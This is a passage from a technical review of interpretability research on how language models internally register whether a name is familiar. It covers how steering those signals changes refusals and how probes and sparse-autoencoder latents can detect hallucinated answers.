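| 800 to 1,000 | "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player, after stray characters |
| 1,100 | "Leo Barnhart", linked with baseball |

The first answer was probably a guess from the German-looking surname. At a strength of 100, the answer became vaguer, and at 200 the model declined. At higher strengths its answers became unreliable, and at 500 it was making things up again. Ferrando and colleagues chose strengths between 400 and 550 for their main experiments, about twice the length of the vector they were changing. So even 200, the lowest strength that made the model decline here, was roughly the length of that vector.

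### An older signal with a new use

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents with sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2. Google's team later trained the model as an assistant and encouraged it to decline during that training. If latents from the base model control refusals in the chat model, then the later training probably connected an existing signal to a new response rather than building a way of recognising names from scratch.

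This would explain why Kang and colleagues could teach a model to decline new unfamiliar questions with a limited number of examples. Lindsey and colleagues propose a similar process for harmful requests, in which a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm and later training connects these to a general refusal. They found very few refusal features when they trained their tools only on the kind of text used for base models.

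The evidence for reuse is still indirect. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so most of the base model's directions will survive in it whether or not it uses them to decline. The strongest test would measure how much the signal affects the answer before and after the later training, while keeping the signal within its usual range.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, made a related comparison in Gemma 2 2B. They used the model's output weights to build a direction that favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". They then measured how far the model's activity pointed along this direction for questions about fake and real things. Questions about real things scored 23 points higher in the base model, but questions about fake things scored 50 points higher in the chat model. Later training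 had reversed the order, as one would expect if it taught the model to treat unfamiliar names with caution.

Other chat models show that this connection does not form by itself and apparently has to be trained. Brzezinka's probes separated real Polish names from fabricated ones in four model families. Brzezinka also checked whether the largest model in each family ever declined to answer. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM never declined in 1,600 answers each, 400 of them about people and places that do not exist. Gemma 4 declined 62% of the time for fabricated names and 44% for real ones. The first three models therefore carry information about familiarity but answer anyway.

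### Whether ordinary values have the same effect

Lindsey et al. and Ferrando et al. both relied on unusually strong changes to features. Such changes show that a feature can affect refusals, but not that it does so when the model runs normally, because a large enough change may activate parts of the model that the feature never affects at its usual values.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this on the latents Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the original results. The known-entity latent separated known names from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400 raised the refusal rate from 33% to 79% on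 400 questions about unknown names.

They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range, above its value on about 95% of the names, raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that the published steering reaches raised them by 12 points, compared with 46 points in the replication, which also added the latent at every later token of the prompt. Much of the published effect may therefore come from changing those later tokens, where the model is about to begin its answer, rather than from changing how it processes the name.

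Their other test avoids artificial values altogether. Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names, and copied the value of a latent from one question to the other. They then calculated

share transferred = change in refusal rate after copying ÷ (refusal rate for unknown names − refusal rate for known names)

A share of 100% would mean that the latent's ordinary value is enough to turn the response to a known name into the response to an unknown one. They also copied the latent's value for a known name into a question about an unknown name, to see how much of the difference disappears. For comparison, they repeated both tests with a broader direction, the difference between the model's average activity on known and unknown names.

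| What they copied | Refusals gained for known names | Refusals lost for unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Gemma declined 41 more of the 148 questions about unknown names than of those about known ones. A 12% share of that difference is a net change of about five questions, and none of the four single-latent results clearly differed from zero.

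The broader directions did much better. In Llama, copying an ordinary value was almost enough to make the model treat a known name as unknown, which is good evidence that recognition affects refusals even at ordinary values. Removing the direction made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma the pattern was reversed. The general idea of the circuit therefore still holds, but the two latents first used as evidence for it seem to carry only a small part of the signal.

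This conflicts less with the weight orthogonalisation result than it appears to. Che and Li changed one layer at one token, whereas orthogonalisation removes a direction everywhere. In their separate test on refusals of instructions, removing a refusal direction at a single place lowered refusals by about 5 points, and removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

The same doubt applies to recall. Che and Li asked questions using either a thing's common name or a rarer one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the common names. Copying the model's whole vector from the common name to the rare one produced nearly the same gain, but copying only the known-entity latent produced none. Although steering with this latent increases attention to unknown names, its ordinary values do not seem to help the model find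 the answer.

### Tests in other models

Other groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph tools for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, reported in 2025 that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. But the later results on refusals about unfamiliar names are mixed.

The clearest success is in Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka took the difference between the model's average activity on well-known athletes and on obscure or fabricated ones, and added it at layer 30 while the model answered.

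| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, steered towards "unfamiliar" | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or fabricated, steered towards "familiar" | 73% | 0% |

The model wrote fluent, made-up biographies of every unknown athlete when it was steered towards "familiar". Steering it equally strongly in random directions never caused a refusal, and at the highest strengths turned the output into nonsense.

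These changes were also much smaller than those in Gemma 2. Going by the published settings, the steering vector that removed every refusal was about 13% as long as the vector it changed, and the one that made the model decline every question was about 39% as long. Ferrando and colleagues had used about 200%. However, the experiment does not settle whether the model normally declines for this reason. Brzezinka steered at every token, including those of the answer, and did not check whether the values occur naturally. Brzezinka also had only 42 athletes in each group and used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it.

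One observation made without steering does support the circuit. Among the well-known athletes, the familiarity signal in Gemma 4's activity predicted which ones it declined to describe (AUROC 0.955), with less familiar names declined more often. Among the obscure and fabricated athletes, the same signal hardly predicted refusals (about 0.6), but activity in the last layers predicted them well (0.96 to 0.98). Familiarity seems to matter most for names near the borderline, and something later in the model determines the response to the rest.

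Two other studies failed to control refusals with a single feature. Galeone and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of fake names and no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model declined. The feature may come too late in the model, since it is in layer 22 of 26, after the heads that extract facts about a name. The latents that Ferrando and colleagues used are in layers 13 and 15.

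Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. One latent separated known from unknown names fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but steering with it did not make the model any better at declining the right questions. Switching off 200 features together had a large effect, well beyond that of switching off 200 random ones, but it made answers about known names less accurate. Incorrect answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. Without checking whether the answers were correct, one could have mistaken the large effect for a success.

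Galeone and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for such failures. They compared their direction for caution with one that favours refusal words such as "cannot". In four models, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. They conclude that detecting a fake name and declining to answer are largely separate computations.

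The angle is weak evidence for that. Brzezinka's familiarity direction was also nearly at right angles to a refusal direction (cosine −0.14), yet it completely controlled refusals, because the layers in between can turn one signal into another. Galeone and colleagues also chose the words for both directions by hand, and "I" and "The" each fall on the same side in both lists, which could account for some of the small overlap. They acknowledge that the angle does not predict behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined every question about a fake name, while Gemma 2 2B had a cosine of 0.12 and made up answers to about 70% of them.

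Factors other than familiarity also affect the decision. Gemma 4 declined 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Claude can also decline for reasons unrelated to missing facts. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a prompt that led the model to play a preschool child made an "I don't know" feature more active, even though the model could normally answer the question.

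## Whether recognising a name means knowing facts about it

Suppose a language model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". It evidently recognises the name, since its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. It may also have the right fact, and answer Honolulu if someone words the question differently. But the answer is false. The example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), and it separates three properties that an internal signal could track:

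- familiarity, or whether the model recognises the name
- whether the model has the fact that the question asks for
- factual reliability, or whether the answer it is about to give is correct.

The familiarity signal at a name forms before the model answers, so it cannot indicate whether the answer will be Chicago or Honolulu. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but gave a wrong answer about him. A model can also guess a violinist's birthplace correctly without knowing any facts about her.

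### Storing a fact and recalling it

A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. A fact about Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, would give two questions about the club and two about the band. They sampled eight answers to each question q and calculated

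g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counted as stored if g exceeded 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the article, and as known if g exceeded 0.5 on all four questions without the article.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Less popular facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

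These percentages probably don't apply to a village footballer, since developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. The article text may also have helped the models guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude easily guessed facts. Still, the results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

A model's familiarity with a name is also weak evidence that it knows a particular fact about the entity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the gap between knowing an entity's name and knowing when it was founded widens as the entity becomes more prominent. Text about a famous bridge repeats its name thousands of times but seldom gives the year it opened. Models answered up to 47% of founding-year questions wrongly, depending on the type of entity, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. The paper suggests that a model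 that does not decline to answer can give any plausible four-digit number.

### Odd strings and obscure names

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), Brzezinka measured familiarity and factual reliability on the same names in four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four types of entity (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 well-known names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 fabricated ones. Each model received 504 prompts, one for each name, asking for a one-sentence answer about who or what the entity was.

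The study tests whether recalling something activates a few neurons strongly, while making something up spreads the activity over many. Brzezinka recorded each neuron's activation aᵢ at the last token of the prompt, and calculated its share of the layer's total squared activation and a measure called the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.25, so the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If their activations are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the IPR is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which rises as activity spreads. Unlike a probe, these measures need no labelled examples.

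The better of the two measures separated well-known names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and entity type. Probes scored 0.99 to 1.00.

The measures separated well-known names from obscure real ones just as well (0.96 to 1.00). This comparison avoids a common objection to such results, that a fabricated name is an odd string of tokens and may disturb a model's activity regardless of what the model knows. Fabricated names cannot explain the latents in Gemma 2 either, because Ferrando and colleagues took all their names from Wikidata.

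Unusual strings may still affect the measures. The measures also separated obscure athletes from fabricated ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably knew nothing about either group. Brzezinka treats this separation as an upper limit on the effect of unusual strings. The lower end of that range may be due to chance, because choosing the best layer and measure can produce an AUROC of about 0.70 even when the labels are shuffled.

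A famous name is also a familiar sequence of words, as "hot dog" is for GPT-2, so a test that uses only real names cannot show whether a model knows about the person or only recognises the words.

### Right and wrong answers about familiar names

To measure factual reliability, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had another model grade the answers about well-known athletes. The last two columns count the well-known athletes for whom all five answers passed.

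| Bielik model | AUROC, well-known vs obscure athletes | Passed strict grading | Passed lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.99 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 1.00 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading there was no famous athlete it described correctly every time. Small models often identified the athlete and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers also failed strict grading only because the length limit cut them off, but the lenient grades rose just as steadily with model size. The familiarity scores are already close to the maximum, so they cannot show whether larger models also recognise names better.

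If the internal measures tracked factual reliability, they should separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Brzezinka tested this for each model with different thresholds for a correct description, and eight of the comparisons had enough athletes in both groups. The spread of activity scored between 0.68 and 0.78. Probes scored between 0.58 and 0.93, but in three of the eight comparisons they did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The 0.93 came from a comparison on the 11B model with only nine wrongly described athletes.

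Disagreement among the five answers seemed to predict errors better (0.78 to 0.87). However, that test also included the obscure and fabricated athletes, so familiarity could explain part of the result.

The Bielik models again made almost no use of the signal, declining to answer in only two of 2,520 responses about athletes. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made them less likely to decline, but Gemma 4 12B often declined under the same instruction.

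### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation for why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. They argue that a model's internal activity mostly reflects whether it is drawing on something it learned about the name, and that a model can do this and still be wrong. Their two kinds of error are:

- *unassociated hallucinations*, in which the answer has little to do with anything the model learned about the name, as when it says that the unfamiliar Brenda Johnston was born in Portland
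- *associated hallucinations*, in which a learned link to the name produces the wrong answer, as when it says that Obama was born in Chicago.

One study tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts each, asking for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. To classify a wrong answer, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They labelled the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

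The threshold is fairly strict, since many correct answers must also fall below their own average. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend moderately on the name. The labels also guarantee that attention to the name will matter more for associated errors, so Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt. This again affected associated errors much as it did correct answers, and unassociated errors much less.

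The vectors at the end of the prompt show what the model does when it lacks facts. In the early layers, their average cosine similarity across prompts was about 0.9. By layer 25 of Llama's 32, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because information about each person had moved the vectors apart, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to the wording that the prompts share. One would expect this if the model were guessing blindly, since its answer would depend mainly on the kind of question. The model also spread its probabilities over more possible answers when it made unassociated errors.

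The kind of error depended strongly on the person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about three in ten of the mistakes. Famous people probably make up a larger share of users' questions than of a random Wikidata sample, which would make associated errors more common in practice.

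Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| The person's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

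The results for Mistral were similar. A person's page views alone did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors, so familiarity could account for much of what the probes detected. The probes did somewhat better than chance on associated errors, so the vectors contain a little information about correctness beyond recall.

Training the model to decline showed the same division between associated and unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues finetuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

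The claim that models "know what they don't know" is partly right. When models have nothing to recall about a name, their internal activity usually differs from when they recall the answer. It differs much less when they recall something that does not answer the question.

### The case for truth signals

Other researchers have found signals that seem to track whether an answer is true. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes that used a model's activity at the key words of its answer to predict whether the answer was wrong. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions. To find out what information the probes used, they blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". This changed only some of the probes' predictions.

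When the probes' predictions stayed the same, removing the question usually didn't change them either, so the evidence for them must come from the answer. Luo and colleagues call this the answer-anchored pathway and find it more often for less popular entities, which the model tends to lack facts about. For popular entities, the probes more often depended on information flowing from the question to the answer.

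"Columbia" is neither true nor false without a question, so a probe that does not use the question may rely on how the answer is written, or on stock answers that the model tends to give when it is guessing. Some answers include separate evidence that a model could check, such as the claim that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, and for these a detector need not depend on recall alone. Luo and colleagues did not separate associated errors from unassociated ones, so their results do not show that the probes can catch the harder kind.

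Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the results of *Inside-Out* (2025). The paper compared ways of ranking possible answers to the same question, so the name was equally familiar in every case. Across three models, a score based on internal activity ranked the answers more accurately than any score based on the model's output, with an average relative gap of 40%. The internal activity therefore carries information about which answer is right, but that information could still be how strongly the model links the name to each answer. The link is usually strongest for the right answer, but it would mislead in a case like Obama and Chicago.

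Negated sentences help separate truth from association. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, meaning that they almost always reversed true and false. Such a probe would label "Paris is not the capital of France" true, presumably because Paris and France are associated. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well, so those layers seem to contain something closer to truth.

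The results may also conflict because the studies tested different subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that separate true from false across many subjects and others that work in only one. The general directions were useful for detection, but the specific ones were better at changing the model's behaviour. The evidence supports the view that models have truth-related signals, but not that any single signal reliably marks a model's own false answers about names it knows well.

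### Being uncertain and being wrong

A model might also carry a signal of its own uncertainty, which would be useful if uncertain answers were usually wrong. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested how far uncertainty overlaps with error in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured uncertainty on multiple-choice questions as the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

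They then searched for SAE latents that differed between groups of answers.

| Type of latent | More active when | Number in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A correct answer is uncertain rather than confident | 700 |
| Incorrectness | A confident answer is wrong rather than correct | 255 |
| Both | Either of these holds | 102 |

Switching off a single uncertainty latent could lower Llama's accuracy by up to 10 points. Switching off incorrectness latents had almost no effect, and their activity predicted errors barely better than chance. Switching off 55 latents of the "both" type made the model far more confident, cutting its average entropy by 75%, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

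Three of the latents that tracked both properties predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.79. This was no better than the entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer options, which scored 0.81. The latents did slightly better than giving the model the option to abstain. When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option, the model chose it for only 9% of questions and got 64% of the rest right. Using the latents to drop about 10% of the questions gave 66% accuracy. The larger gain that Patel and colleagues emphasise, from 62% to 81%, requires leaving almost half the questions unanswered.

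Uncertainty and incorrectness therefore seem to be partly separate inside these models, but the evidence for the incorrectness latents is weak. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of latents, so some may be chance results, which would also explain why these latents had no effect. In Llama, only 7.5% of them kept their label when the researchers used the median to separate confident from uncertain answers. Multiple-choice questions also supply the possible answers, whereas a model asked about an unfamiliar violinist has to come up with one.

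### Right answers inside wrong ones

When a model gives a wrong answer, its middle layers may still contain traces of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for these traces in eight models with one to eight billion parameters, using questions about facts from Wikidata. They studied cases in which the model preferred another token to the first token of the right answer. In each case, they tested whether the right token could be read from the middle layers more strongly than up to eight decoys taken from answers to other questions of the same kind.

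They read the layers in three ways. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The second is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, and the third is a trained probe.

| Way of reading | Failures in which the right token was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Corrected logit lens | 33–43% |
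| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real methods agree | 10–16% |

With eight decoys, random choice would rank the right token first in one case out of nine, or 11%, which is close to the result for random labels. The real methods clearly did better, but they often disagreed about which failures contained the answer. The control also may not rule out blind guessing, because if right answers tend to be more common than the decoys, a method that merely favours common answers would beat it too.

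Questions that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another give stronger evidence that it holds the particular fact. Ruscio and Thompson took the vector at the end of the successful prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the model, and copied it into the failed one. This recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a different question. The comparison used only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but it shows that some wrong answers are due to the question's format rather than a missing fact, much as Calderon and colleagues found for recall.

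The model picks the token with the highest final score, so an error occurs when

score of the right token − score of its strongest rival < 0

Ruscio and Thompson split this gap into one part from the model's average final vector and another specific to the question. In 67% to 82% of failures, the average vector already favoured the wrong token. This is consistent with the model having a default preference that was too strong for the facts about a particular name to override. The average vector also tended to favour common tokens, but removing the direction linked to word frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of the failures.

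Raising the right token's score directly fixed many more failures. Setting the final vector's component for that token to the level typical of successful answers made it the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct. A model pushed to begin with "New" can still write "New York" when the answer is New Delhi. The method also requires knowing the answer in advance.

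Failures where the right token was readable with the logit lens were no easier to fix than others, and often harder. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating a readable token as something the model believes. Their figures come from a revision of the study, which corrected an error that had distorted many of the original results.

### Asking the model what it knows

Asking a model whether it recognises a name is the simplest test, but an unreliable one. As described earlier, when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about. The larger Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly. On the same names, the latents separate known from unknown far better than the model's own answers do.

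The question is also ambiguous, because "know" can mean recognising a name or having facts about it. In the first sense, a model could reasonably answer yes about a famous bridge even if it had not learned when the bridge opened.

Newer models are better at reporting whether a name is familiar, but some still claim to recognise people who do not exist. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models recognised nearly all the public figures in its test. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the made-up names as specific people.

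It is more reliable to have the model show what it knows. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) gave models a person's name, role and field, asked an open question, and gave credit only for specific facts. A generic biography that suited the role received no credit, so a model could not score well with a template. An open question also avoids penalising a model that knows something about the person but not the one fact a narrower question would ask for.

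### What "self-knowledge" can mean

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents they found may reflect a form of self-knowledge, though it may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other kinds. The term fits in a limited sense, because the latents carry information about whether Gemma 2 can recall anything about a song, which is a fact about the model itself. Such information can also affect whether a model declines to answer.

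This does not require the model to have a description of itself. Recalling facts about a name may leave stronger activity than failing to recall any, and later layers could learn to respond to the difference. In Cheang's tests on Llama, middle-layer vectors at names were about 5% shorter when they led to unassociated errors than when they led to correct answers, but almost the same length when they led to associated errors. A signal based on this difference would therefore detect errors about Brenda Johnston but miss those about Barack Obama.

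Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to knowing that an answer is wrong. In the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, they excluded refusals and found a latent that separated correct from wrong answers before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the latent was active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. But the wrong answers probably included more unfamiliar names than the correct ones, and the test did not control for this.

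Comparing correct and wrong answers about equally familiar names would give better evidence. Any signal that separated them would also have to work on new kinds of questions, and the model would have to use it when asked whether its answer was right. The closest existing test compares correct answers with associated errors. The best probe in that test reached an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral.

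## Detecting fabrication from a model's internal activity

A probe that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones can also serve as an alarm that goes off when the probe's score passes a chosen threshold.

A detector's designer has to choose which token and layer to read. A detector that reads the last token of the prompt can warn of fabrication before the model writes anything, but it can only estimate how likely the question is to cause it. Reading the tokens of the answer makes it possible to pick out one made-up name among many real ones, though only as the model writes it.

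The labels matter just as much, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. A probe trained to separate real names from invented ones learns to detect unfamiliar names. Training it on right and wrong answers instead should teach it to detect errors, including errors about familiar names, which Cheang and colleagues found much harder to catch.

The classifier can be simple. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the average vector for factual answers with the average for hallucinated ones in three models with seven or eight billion weights. The difference between the two averages gives a single direction, which separated the answers with an AUROC of 0.83. After that direction was removed, a probe did no better than chance (0.50). A plain linear probe on the full vector scored 0.95, and 12 alternative designs did no better.

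The best layer differed between models, but neighbouring layers were nearly as good, and averaging probes from five layers raised the score only to 0.954. These answers were taken from datasets. A detector in real use would probably score lower, because it has to judge what the model itself writes.

### Training on one kind of name and testing on others

A useful detector should work on kinds of names that were not in its training data. Ardoin and colleagues built their dataset to test this. Its 1,510 questions fall into eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law, and art and culture. Half the questions in each category concern well-known things and half concern unknown or invented ones. The researchers invented names with the help of chatbots and used a search engine to confirm that the names had no major results.

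The researchers recorded Llama 3 8B's activation vectors at the last token of the prompt, in layer 14 of 32. Without using the labels, they compressed each vector to two numbers with *sparse principal component analysis*, which looks for the directions along which the vectors vary most while using only some of the numbers in each vector. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using these two numbers.

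The table shows the average accuracy on the other seven categories after training on one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training questions | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 96% | 92% | 95% |
| Art and culture | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Proteins | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Law | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| English words | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| French words | 84% | 83% | 88% |
| Airports | 74% | 68% | 57% |
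| Medicine | 51% | 92% | 94% |

Classifiers trained on one category usually work well on others. In Llama, a classifier trained only on questions about celebrities correctly classified 99% of the protein questions and 95% of the airport questions. These categories have little in common except that the model knows some of the names in each and not others.

For Llama, a classifier trained only on medical questions scored exactly 50% on five other categories, as it would if it gave every question the same label. Yet a classifier trained on all the other categories labeled 92.5% of the medical questions correctly, so the signal was present in them.

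Ardoin and colleagues suspect the compression step. Because it ignores the labels, it can keep some other difference between the questions and discard the one that matters. Their results for Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model with no attention heads, support this. Training on medical questions gave 53% accuracy on the other categories with compression and 89% without it. Medical questions also worked well as training data in both Qwen models, where airport questions were the worst, so the medical topic evidently doesn't hide the signal in general.

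These scores are based on labels that record whether the name was known, not what the model said about it. Llama made up a function for the fake protein Catalophorin but correctly replied that there was no evidence of a film called *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, yet both questions count as cases to detect. The classifier therefore finds questions that are likely to lead to fabrication, and it will flag some that the model answered without fabricating anything.

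### Asking for the last letter of a name

The detector might only be reacting to the odd spelling of invented names. To check, Ardoin and colleagues trained it on questions that contain the same names but require no knowledge of the person or word, such as "What is the last letter of Marie Curie?" They then tested it on ordinary questions from the other categories.

| Question used in training | Celebrity names | English words |
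|---|---|---|
| Describe the person or define the word | 90–94% | 89–95% |
| Give a date of birth or a synonym | 94% | 84% |
| Give the last letter | 50% | 58% |
| Say whether it rhymes with another word | 48% | 46% |
| Write it backwards | 71% | 67% |

Any oddity in the names would have been present for every question, so it cannot easily explain the high scores. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to a question that calls for facts about the name, rather than to the name alone.

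This seems at odds with the latents in Gemma 2, which mark a name as known or unknown at the name's last token, before the model has read what the question asks. The results could both be true if the model registers familiarity at the name but carries it to the end of the prompt only when the answer depends on it. The control also does not rule out that familiarity is still present at the end of a last-letter question, but in a direction that the compression step discarded.

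Writing a name backwards gave intermediate scores. Perhaps a model can more easily spell out a name it has seen often, in which case familiarity would affect this task too.

The practical benefit would be a detector that raises no false alarm when someone asks for a rhyme for an invented name. The published control does not quite test this, because its detector was trained on last-letter questions and tested on factual ones. A user would want to know how often a detector trained on factual questions raises false alarms on last-letter ones.

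### Detecting wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues used labels for right and wrong answers to find the Gemma 2B latent described earlier, which predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They read the residual stream at the markers between the question and the answer, where the model may gather information about the whole question. For each latent they calculated

t = (average when right − average when wrong) ÷ standard error of the difference

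The researchers kept only the latents that gave strong results for all three of films, cities and songs. They excluded basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them. The best latent, in layer 13 of 18, scores well below the latents for recognising names.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, combined 100 latents instead of using one. They worked with Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,072 latents per layer. They first looked for the layers in which activity on hallucinated answers moves furthest from the average for factual ones, and settled on layers 23 to 35 of 42. They then scored each latent by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

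Cᵢ = aᵢ **d**ᵢ · (**u**_wrong − **u**_right)

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and **u**_wrong and **u**_right are the vectors the model uses to score the two possible tokens. If a latent has an activation of 8 and **d**ᵢ · (**u**_wrong − **u**_right) is 0.4, the latent raises the wrong token's score by 3.2 relative to the right token's. The detector was a linear probe on the 100 highest-scoring latents.

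| Method | Same dataset as training (HaluEval) | New dataset (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, which uses the full vectors | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA, a simpler probe on the full vectors | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers | 0.63 | 0.72 |

HalluSAE had a large advantage on the original dataset but beat HaloScope by only 1.5 points on the new one. The choice of layers mattered little, since using all 42 gave 0.91 and 0.79, but the choice of latents mattered more.

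The examples that most strongly activated one of the latents were all cases in which the model gave 1993 instead of the correct year. Another latent was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. If the first latent promotes 1993 regardless of the question, then 1993 would be a stock answer with an identifiable source inside the model. But Chen and colleagues picked these latents because their strongest examples were so uniform, and they describe only the ten strongest for each. They also did not test whether 1993 appears more often for unfamiliar names.

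### SAE latents against plain probes

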